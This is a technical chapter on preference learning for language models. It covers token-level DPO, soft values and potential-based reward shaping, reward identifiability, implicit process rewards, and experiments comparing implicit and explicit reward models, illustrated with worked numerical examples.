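So far we have treated a response as a single choice from a list, but a language model generates it one token at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederive DPO for this setting. The state is the *prefix* s, which is the prompt plus the response so far. The action is the next token a, and appending it to s gives exactly one new prefix, s′.

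A response's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over its tokens:

log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ).

Any distribution over whole responses can be written as a set of next-token probabilities, so generating responses token by token does not change the optimal unrestricted policy. The log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy is a sum with one term per token, and some developers now use these terms as rewards for individual steps.

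### The soft value of a prefix

To find out what a token's log-ratio measures, let each token earn a reward r(s,a), and let the response's reward be the total. (In standard RLHF, only the last token earns anything.) Then work backwards from the end of the response. When one token remains, the choice is the one-step problem solved earlier, with tokens in place of responses, and the best attainable objective is β times the log of the partition function. One token earlier, choosing a earns r(s,a) and leads to a prefix whose best objective we already know, so the sum of the two acts as the reward in another one-step problem. Repeating this gives

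V(s) = β · log Σ π_ref(a|s) · exp( (r(s,a) + V(s′))/β ),

where the sum runs over next tokens and V is zero once the response is complete. V(s) is the *soft value* of the prefix, the highest expected future reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy can obtain from s onwards. Substituting the equation into itself shows that V(s) is also β·log of the average of exp(R/β), where R is the reward still to come and the average is over the reference policy's completions of s. For the prompt alone, V(x) is β·log Z(x).

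The one-step formula also gives the optimal next-token probabilities, and taking logs yields

β · log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

A token's log-ratio therefore measures the reward it earns immediately plus the change it makes in the soft value. In reinforcement learning, this is the token's *advantage*. When we add up the advantages over a response, the intermediate soft values cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the total reward minus V(x), which is the implicit reward from the earlier sections.

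### Credit for a reward that comes at the end

Suppose there are four possible responses, aa, ab, ba and bb. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.25, and β is 1. Only bb has a nonzero reward, log 5 (about 1.609), which is given at the last token.

After a first token a, every completion has reward 0, so V(a) = 0. After a first token b, exp(R) is 1 for one completion and 5 for the other, so V(b) = log 3 ≈ 1.099. For the prompt, V(x) = log((1 + 3)/2) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. The optimal policy chooses b as the first token with probability 3/4. After a first b, it chooses b again with probability 5/6.

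| Response | Reward | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio | Sum | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.125 |
| ab | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.125 |
| ba | 0 | 0.405 | −1.099 | −0.693 | 0.125 |
| bb | 1.609 | 0.405 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.625 |

Both tokens of bb receive credit, 0.405 and 0.511, although the whole reward came with the second. The first b also receives 0.405 in ba, which earns nothing, because b was a good start even though the second token led to no reward. A positive log-ratio therefore means that a token improved the response's prospects, not necessarily that people liked the token.

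Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in Pythia 2.8B after training it with DPO on comparisons of whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed two facts, raising the salary from 38k to 250k and turning an entry-level position into a management one. The wrong tokens stood out in the log-ratios, while the other tokens kept similar values. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples judged by eye. Similar localisation can occur without preference training. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the same tokens with and without a user profile in its prompt, and reports that the differences were concentrated on tokens related to the profile.

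The log-ratio equation also explains why searching for likely text can replace searching with a separate value function. Up to a constant, β·log π* of a prefix equals its reward so far, plus β·log π_ref, plus the soft value of what is still to come. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several promising prefixes at each step. Five beams raised their DPO models' win rates by 10–15%, but more beams produced much longer summaries and lower win rates. They interpret this decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

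### What the policy leaves open

The same policy is optimal for many different token rewards. Here are three sets of rewards for the example:

| Token rewards | First a | First b | Either token after a | a after b | b after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.609 |
| Half in advance | 0 | 0.805 | 0 | −0.805 | 0.805 |
| The log-ratios | −0.693 | 0.405 | 0 | −1.099 | 0.511 |

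The second row pays half the reward as soon as the response starts with b and takes it back if the second token is a. In general, *potential-based shaping* chooses any function Φ of the prefix and changes the rewards to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that such changes leave the optimal policy the same. Over a whole response, the changes add up to Φ at the end minus Φ(x), so if Φ is zero for every complete response, the total reward shifts by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues leave this condition out of their definition of equivalent rewards, though their theorem requires values to be zero at the end. The condition is needed because setting Φ(bb) to −1.609 and Φ to zero elsewhere would cancel the only reward in the example.

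*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterises all the rewards that fit a given policy when the objective includes an entropy term, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. If the policy gives every action positive probability, then for any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and has v as its soft value, so the policy provides no information about v.

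The example has three prefixes where the policy must choose between two tokens, so there are six token rewards. The policy has only three independent probabilities, which leaves three free numbers in the rewards. One is the prompt-only shift, which adds the same amount to the total reward of each of the four complete responses. The other two move reward between tokens without changing any total. Comparisons of complete responses can't determine these two either, because under the Bradley–Terry model people's choices depend only on the totals.

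Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour in a second environment can remove the ambiguity. If two policies are optimal for the same reward under different discount rates, or under sufficiently different transitions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. There is little opportunity for this with text, because adding a token to a prefix always has the same effect. Changing only β or the reference policy doesn't help, since the same Φ cancels both times. Two discount rates would determine the token rewards in the example up to one constant for each position, but RLHF normally uses no discounting.

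A reward that follows the same rule at every time step is identifiable over a finite number of steps only if all states can be reached in the same number of steps. Prefixes fail this condition because a ten-token prefix is reached only after ten steps, and an eleven-token prefix only after eleven.

The simplest way to make token rewards identifiable is to assume that only the last token has a nonzero reward. The response's total reward then determines every token's reward up to the prompt-only shift. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead estimates a particular least-squares representative of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Either choice gives a definite answer, but we cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether that answer is right.

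### Why a next-token softmax is not log-linear

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The logit of token a is u_a·h(s), where h(s) is the network's last hidden state and u_a is a list of weights for that token. This looks like a log-linear policy, and for a single token it is one if training changes only the weights. For a whole response, however, adding up the logs gives

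log π(y|x) = Σ u_a·h(s) − Σ log N(s), with N(s) = Σ exp( u_a′·h(s) ).

The first sum is linear in the weights, as a log-linear policy requires. But each normaliser N(s) depends on the prefix s, and different responses pass through different prefixes. Two responses to the same prompt share N(x) and any other normalisers up to the point where they diverge. The normalisers after that point generally don't cancel.

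To see the effect, take a feature that is 1 when b follows b and 0 otherwise, with a weight of log 5. We can use it either to score the four whole responses or to set the logits of individual tokens:

| Policy | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear over whole responses | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Softmax over next tokens | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.417 |

The log-linear policy is the optimum. The softmax policy chooses the second token correctly but starts with b only half the time, because the feature is zero for both first tokens. Its implicit reward is 1.10 higher for ab than for ba, although both have a true reward of zero.

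Reaching the optimum requires the first logit of b to exceed that of a by log 3, which is V(b) − V(a). In general, the optimal logits are

log π_ref(a|s) + ( r(s,a) + V(s′) )/β,

up to a constant for each prefix. They must therefore encode the value of what might follow, even when the reward itself is simple. Soft values are not linear in the reward weights. Doubling the reward of bb to log 25 raises V(b) from log 3 to log 13, or about 2.565, whereas doubling V(b) would give 2.197.

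Nika and colleagues make a similar point about decision processes with deterministic transitions. Their condition for a log-linear optimum requires features that cover both immediate and expected future reward features. They argue that a policy may therefore need many more dimensions than the reward, which favours RLHF in their bounds. The condition is incomplete because they define future value as expected reward alone. The exact solution also subtracts the future KL penalty, which those features may not be able to express.

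### Implicit process rewards

An *outcome reward model* scores a complete response, while a *process reward model* scores each step, such as a line in a maths solution. Labelling every step is expensive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an outcome model on labels for whole solutions, using β·log(π/π_ref) as its score. They then calculate a score for each step by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens. (The term *implicit process reward model* can be broader. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) applies it to various methods that learn step rewards without step labels.)

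The justification for the step scores is that β times the log-ratio of a prefix equals β·log of the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's completions of that prefix, where r̂ is the implicit reward of the finished response. This follows because averaging π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over those completions gives the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the prefix. The identity holds even for badly trained models, so it guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's own outcome score, but not that the outcome score is correct.

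The result is an exponential average of the outcome reward, not an exact expectation as Yuan and colleagues call it, and it lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. In the example, the average reward after a first b is 0.805 and the maximum is 1.609. The soft value is 0.837 at β = 10, but 1.575 at β = 0.05, which their main experiments use. With a small β, a prefix therefore scores almost as well as its best completion, even if half its completions fail. A number between two poor estimates isn't necessarily closer to the truth than both of them. This weakens Yuan and colleagues' argument that, because the score lies between the two extremes, it should be more accurate than sampling-based labels, which tend to err in one direction or the other.

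In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on eight sampled solutions to each of about 33,000 maths problems, with each solution labelled correct or incorrect. The trained model was then used to choose the best of several new solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. It did better than the paper's version of Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by sampling continuations from it, and used less than 1/38 as much training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement.

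These are strong practical results, but choosing good solutions is a different test from assigning credit correctly. The selection rule also depends on how reward is divided among steps, because it scores each solution by its lowest-scoring step. If each token in the two-token example counts as a step, the log-ratios give aa a score of −0.693 and ba a score of −1.099, although their rewards are equal. If the whole reward came at the end, the lowest score would be 0 for all four responses, including bb. Summing the step scores would avoid this dependence, since shaping changes every response's total by the same amount.

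One of the training losses, cross-entropy, needs no pairs. It treats σ(r̂) as the probability that a solution is correct, so the value of r̂ itself matters, not just the differences between solutions. But the values of r̂ are constrained, because exp(r̂/β) must average to one under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the trained policy always solves it, with the correct solutions in the same proportions as before. Each correct solution is then 1/0.9 times as likely as it was. At β = 0.05 its implicit reward is only 0.005, and its predicted chance of being correct is 50.1%. The implicit reward still ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, which is enough for choosing among them, but the predicted probabilities are far off.

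More recent methods use token log-ratios during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) acknowledges that shaping makes token rewards non-unique and adopts the log-ratio as a reproducible convention. It also accounts for the reference policy's entropy at each position, on the grounds that log-ratios are noisier where the reference spreads its probability over many tokens. *EP-GRPO* (2026) uses the log-ratio as a signal in reinforcement learning but sets the direction of the update by the outcome of the whole response. This is sensible because a log-ratio measures how the policy has moved from the reference, and a policy still in training may have moved the wrong way.

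### When a user or a tool supplies part of the text

In a conversation, the user writes some of the text, and an agent's record includes the output of tools such as search engines. The policy can't control these passages, but applying the exponential formula to whole *trajectories* (complete sequences of the model's tokens and outside replies) would change the passages' probabilities.

Suppose a tool supplies the second token in the example, returning a or b with equal probability. The trajectory formula still gives bb a probability of 0.625, which would require the tool to return b five times out of six after a first b. The policy can change only the first token. Starting with b has an expected reward of 0.805, so at β = 1 the optimal probability of b is 0.691, lower than the 0.75 the formula implies.

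With random transitions, the correct equation is

β · log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where the average is over the possible outside replies. The values no longer cancel along a trajectory, because the prefix that actually occurs may be better or worse than average. In the example, bb and ba now have the same log-ratio, 0.324, although their rewards are 1.609 and 0. The policy would be the same if both had a reward of 0.805, so even the totals are no longer identifiable from it.

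This can make DPO favour the option with the lower expected reward. Suppose that starting with a always earns 0, while starting with b earns 20 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. The expected reward of b is 1.1, and the optimal policy at β = 1 chooses it 75% of the time. But when annotators compare finished trajectories, b beats a only about 34% of the time, so DPO chooses b at that same rate. RLHF can avoid this error by learning the reward of each trajectory and averaging over the tool's replies.

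Nika and colleagues therefore restrict their version of DPO for decision processes to deterministic transitions. They penalise the divergence between *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, with less weight on later steps. The solution contains an unknown multiplier, similar to a soft value, for every state. With deterministic transitions, these multipliers cancel along a trajectory except at the starting state, which both compared trajectories share. Unlike the usual penalty, this one makes the loss count early tokens more often than late ones, because for text the occupancy log-ratio at a token is the sum of all token log-ratios up to that point.

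A tool whose output depends only on its input, such as a calculator, causes no difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues also suggest DPO for multi-turn conversations and for agents that browse the web, but their derivation doesn't cover replies that vary at random. Developers who try it should at least exclude text the model didn't write from the log-ratio, since the true probability of that text is the same under both policies. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) excludes such text from a related token score, the change in a token's log-probability when the model also sees a grading rubric. This exclusion prevents the model's predictions of a tool's output from counting as reward, but people's judgement of the finished trajectory still depends on what the tool returned.

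## Trained language models used as reward models

The earlier cases assumed exact optimisation, data that cover the relevant responses, or a simple policy class. None of these assumptions holds for a real language model trained with DPO, but developers may still use its log-ratios to score responses that never appeared in training. Researchers judge how well this works by comparing it with an ordinary reward model.

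An *explicit reward model*, the usual kind, applies a linear head with weights w to the last hidden state h(x,y) of the response, so its score is w·h(x,y). An *implicit reward model* scores responses by DPO's implicit reward, usually with the model before training as the reference policy. In a matched comparison, both start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so they differ only in how they turn the network's output into a score. The explicit model uses one hidden state for the whole response, while the implicit model sums a log-ratio over all tokens.

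The usual measure is *accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%.

### Early comparisons

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models from three small open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the training dataset's held-out pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so neither kind had an advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. They report that the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average, and by 7% at most, on new data.

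Further tests changed either the prompts or the responses. In one, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts came from the training distribution but a different language model wrote the responses. The explicit model did better in both.

The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label new responses. The policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit model and to 11.13% with the implicit one.

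Explicit reward models also held the top places on the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024. This is weaker evidence, because models on a public leaderboard differ in size and training data as well as in how they compute the reward.

### Six models under matched conditions

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared closely matched explicit and implicit reward models. They trained both kinds from each of six instruction-tuned models in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data was 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and both kinds reached over 99.3% accuracy on it.

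The tests used 200 pairs from each of seven sets. Three of the sets contained the UltraFeedback test responses after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased them or translated them into French or Spanish. The other three new sets covered mathematics and code. Each row below summarises 18 comparisons, from six models with three random seeds each. Accuracies less than one percentage point apart count as a tie.

| Test set | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
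|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased | 100% | 0% | 0% | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| French | 72.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Spanish | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 22.2% | 0% | 77.8% | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 38.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 0% | 27.8% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Explicit reward models won 87% of comparisons on the three reworded sets, and implicit reward models won 63% on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording but do as well or better when the subject changes.

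The accuracies support a narrower version of the first claim, that implicit models were less accurate on reworded responses. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy about equally, by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit models, so nearly all of the gap on paraphrases was already present on the original responses. Translation into French lowered accuracy by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit models. Razin and colleagues explain the gap on the original test set by arguing that new responses on familiar subjects are themselves a change of wording.

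That gap also conflicts with the earlier finding of Lin and colleagues, who saw almost no difference on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The amount of data may explain the conflict. Razin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 pairs, whereas Lin and colleagues made one or two passes over their datasets and chose separate training settings for each kind of model. The two results would both make sense if an implicit model needs more comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

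The 18 comparisons in each row share the same 200 test pairs, so they are not independent. For a single model with 65% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test pairs is about 3.4 points. This uncertainty matters little for the 10.6-point gap on UltraFeedback, but more for the 2.9-point gap in French.

A second experiment trained the same six models on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from RewardMATH. The other mathematics set now differed from the training data in wording, and the chat data differed in subject.

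| Test set | Explicit wins | Implicit wins | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | 16.7% | 16.7% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 100% | 0% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 38.9% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Paraphrased | 55.5% | 27.8% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| French | 38.9% | 38.9% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Spanish | 55.6% | 22.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardBench code | 11.1% | 88.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

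The win rates on the four chat sets mean little, because both kinds of model did slightly worse than guessing. The two kinds differed much more on RewardBench maths. Explicit models trained on mathematics ranked almost every pair correctly, while implicit models trained on mathematics scored 51.5%, below the 73.7% scored by implicit models trained on chat.

An accuracy of 98.8% is surprisingly high for models this small trained on 1,000 examples. The correct solutions in both datasets may share some feature of presentation that a linear head can easily detect. If so, the explicit models also relied on a superficial cue that happened to work on the second dataset too.

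### Why the particular tokens matter

To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues work out how one training step on one pair changes the reward of another response. They freeze the network that produces the hidden states, so training changes only the linear head w in the explicit model and only the weights that turn hidden states into next-token logits in the implicit model.

Suppose a question has four possible one-token answers. The policy gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each, and "no" and "nope" 0.1 each. In the training pair, "yes" beats "no". Let the hidden state at the end of the response be a single number that reflects its meaning: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −1 for "no" and −0.9 for "nope". With β = 1 and a prompt whose hidden state has length 1, a small step changes the rewards in these proportions:

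| | yes | sure | no | nope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | +2.0 | +1.8 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Implicit model | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

The explicit model adds the difference between the two trained responses' hidden states, 1 − (−1) = 2, to its head. Every answer's reward then changes by twice its own hidden state, so "sure" gains almost as much as "yes". In general, for a new prompt x̄ and response ȳ, the change is proportional to

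h(x̄,ȳ) · ( h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) ).

The implicit model's step raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "no" by 1. Because "yes" is more likely than "no", the log of the normaliser rises by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which subtracts 0.3 from every log-probability. The reward for "sure" therefore falls, even though it means the same as "yes", and its lead over "nope" does not change.

For longer responses, the implicit model's change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Write a for a token that follows prefix s in the new response, and b for one that follows prefix t in the training response. The similarity of the two prefixes' hidden states (their inner product) is multiplied by the coefficient

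ρ = 1[a = b] − π(a|t) − π(b|s) + Σ π(c|s)·π(c|t),

where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all tokens c. Pairings with the chosen response count positively and pairings with the rejected one negatively. In the example, ρ is 0.54 for "yes" with itself and −0.46 for "sure" with "yes". It is most negative when two different tokens are both likely in each other's place, which is often true of synonyms. Raising the reward of a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

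A theorem gives an extreme case of this. Suppose that all training responses are one token long, the hidden states stay frozen, and both kinds of model can fit the training pairs. Gradient descent with a small enough step size then leaves the implicit model with an accuracy of exactly 50% on any pairs of tokens that were absent from the training responses. The two normalisers in each training pair cancel, so no step changes the weights of an absent token, and the implicit rewards of two such tokens remain equal, as they were at the start.

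The explicit model's head converges in direction to the *max-margin separator*, the direction that separates chosen from rejected hidden states by the widest margin. The head eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this separator does. This may be all new pairs or none, depending on how well the hidden states reflect what people care about.

In this failure, both models fit the training data but generalise differently to new responses, whereas in the three-response example the policy class could not express the true reward. Real implicit reward models do better than the theorem predicts. After training on English responses, they ranked French ones with 61.6% accuracy, presumably because training also changed the hidden states and the two languages share some tokens.

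A small experiment with all parameters trainable produced a much stronger effect. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

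An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit models ranked almost every paraphrased pair backwards, which may be due to the choice of wording. Half of the rejected training responses began with "My", as did both agreeing paraphrases, "My response would be certainly" and "My response would be absolutely". The disagreeing paraphrases began with "I lean toward". Training lowers the log-ratio of an initial "My", which reduces the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases. This error illustrates reliance on tokens, but different paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

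Razin and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to test two other explanations for the explicit model's advantage on reworded responses. The advantage remained when they averaged the hidden states of all the response's tokens. It also remained when they dropped the reference policy from the implicit reward. A third kind of reward model, which uses the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct, behaved much like the explicit model.

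### Is generating harder than verifying?

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it is also a policy. For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. If an implicit model has to learn to produce good responses before it can recognise them, it has more to learn than a model that only checks them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make this argument mainly about policies. They ask why RLHF and online DPO often beat ordinary DPO, even though the reward model contains no information beyond the starting model and the comparisons. They answer that a simple reward can be learned from fewer comparisons than the policy that is optimal for it, and that reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

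*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. One round of online DPO from that policy, with an explicit reward model choosing the best and worst of 25 new summaries, raised this to 59.3%. For two-word summaries, the win rate rose only from 21.9% to 23.2%. There was no gain when the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, a task in which checking is about as hard as writing. Both results fit the hypothesis that online training helps when checking a summary is easier than writing one.

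The same work extends the argument to reward models. An optimal policy's token logits must encode the value of what might follow, as the two-token example in the previous section showed, so fitting an implicit reward means learning this more complicated object. As evidence, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares how much probability three kinds of reward model give to held-out choices, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5:

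| Model size | DPO log-ratio | Log-probability without a reference | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 0.526 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.610 |

These numbers depend on the size of the reward differences as well as their signs. A model that ranks every pair correctly but always by a difference of 0.1 scores only 0.525. The explicit models were trained with ten times DPO's learning rate, so part of the gap may reflect how far each model had moved from its starting point. A further test uses only rankings, so the size of the differences doesn't affect it. Each model picked the summary it ranked highest from up to 25 candidates. With the largest numbers of candidates, the explicit model's picks were the best and the DPO model's were the worst.

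Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward model can verify correct responses without being able to generate them. Multiplying a reference policy's probability for every correct response by exp(δ/β), then normalising, gives a policy whose implicit reward is δ higher for every correct response than for any incorrect one. If a correct response had a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy and δ = β, its probability under the new policy is still about 2.7 in a trillion.

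Any implicit reward model that separates all correct responses from all incorrect ones by at least δ must multiply the odds of a correct response by at least exp(δ/β). At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a margin of 1 means a factor of about 10⁴³. A policy that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a correct response would then answer correctly almost every time. For a model to verify responses accurately but still fail to generate correct ones, the margin must be small relative to β or correct responses must be extraordinarily rare to begin with.

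The experiment used *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method efficiently finds a valid one in every large network. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On 200 new networks, the implicit model's accuracy was 0.993 and the explicit model's was 0.980. The implicit model never produced a valid route when asked to generate one for each training and test network.

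This refutes the claim that an implicit model must learn to generate correct responses before it can rank them. It also shows that a large gap between generating and verifying does not always put implicit models at a disadvantage. Their lead of 0.013 amounts to fewer than three test pairs, so the result is better called a tie. But ranking selected pairs is easier than separating every correct response from every incorrect one, and the test's only incorrect responses were wrong orderings of the points.

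The result does not settle whether implicit reward models need more comparisons on other tasks, which is the subject of Swamy and colleagues' statistical argument. It also does not affect their explanation of why policies trained by RLHF can outperform those trained by DPO. A DPO policy that recognises valid routes but never produces one is a poor policy, and Razin and colleagues accept that the generation–verification gap may explain differences between policies.

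Very short responses could help to separate the two explanations. With one-token responses, the reward and the optimal policy are about equally complicated, so the argument from generation implies little difference between the reward models, while the theorem about absent tokens implies a large one. The agree-or-disagree experiment, with responses of only a few words, found a large difference in ranking. The experiment with two-word summaries found almost no difference, but it compared policies, and a reward model that ranks better need not produce a better policy. Measuring both reward models' accuracy on the two-word summaries would be a more direct test.

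### A newer benchmark

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, evaluates the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO. The table compares it with some of the explicit reward models on choosing between two responses and on choosing the best of several.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy in choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
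| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 67.99% | 46.62% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 64.66% | 42.06% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Explicit | 61.91% | 38.23% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.38% | 31.07% |

The implicit model was the least accurate of the five in all four of the benchmark's categories (chat, writing, reasoning and safety). Its accuracy on pairs was only about five points better than guessing. The models were trained on different data, so the table does not show how much of the gap comes from using a log-ratio. Even so, a developer who needs a reward model should not assume that the implicit reward of a released DPO model will be accurate enough.

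### What ranking accuracy leaves out

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) restates, as a lemma, the earlier result that an optimal policy's implicit reward gives the correct reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Testing whether a trained model achieves this requires the sizes of the differences, but accuracy depends only on their signs. *RMGAP* can therefore leave the positive factor β out of its formula for the implicit reward without affecting the accuracies.

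Suppose three pairs of responses, each to a different prompt, have true reward differences of 0.5, 1 and 2, and a model estimates them as 5, 0.1 and 3:

| | Differences | Expected accuracy | Average Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5, 1, 2 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Estimated reward | 5, 0.1, 3 | 74% | 0.99 |

The accuracies are equal because all the signs agree. The estimated differences are so far off that their loss is higher than the 0.69 from guessing. The true reward reaches only 74% because people sometimes choose the response with the lower reward. Without knowing how noisy the labels are, we can't tell whether the explicit models' 75.2% on UltraFeedback is close to the best possible accuracy.

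Low accuracy can still rule out recovery. The implicit models that ranked nearly all the agreeing and disagreeing paraphrases backwards had not recovered a reward for agreement.

In the chat experiment of Razin and colleagues, both kinds of model ended with an average training loss below 0.04, which requires an average reward difference of at least 3.2 between the chosen and rejected responses. A constant difference of 3.2 would mean that people choose the better response 96% of the time. Unless the labels contained very little noise, the models had exaggerated the differences on their training pairs, as we would expect from the earlier analysis of one-label datasets. At β = 0.01, an average difference of at least 3.2 also means that training raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by at least 320 on average.

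Razin and colleagues also report the average absolute difference between the two rewards in a test pair, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the test set. On UltraFeedback this was 1.01 for explicit reward models and 0.81 for implicit ones. They note that larger differences help reinforcement learning, but the measure doesn't show whether the differences are correct. It also changes when rewards are shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because the standard deviation is taken across prompts. For example, adding 10 to both rewards for half of the prompts could make the measure much smaller.

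A direct test would use simulated annotators who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a known reward. Researchers could then compare the implicit reward differences with the true ones on new responses. With human annotators, they could collect repeated choices on each held-out pair and check whether annotators choose the response with the higher implicit reward about 73% of the time when the predicted difference is 1.
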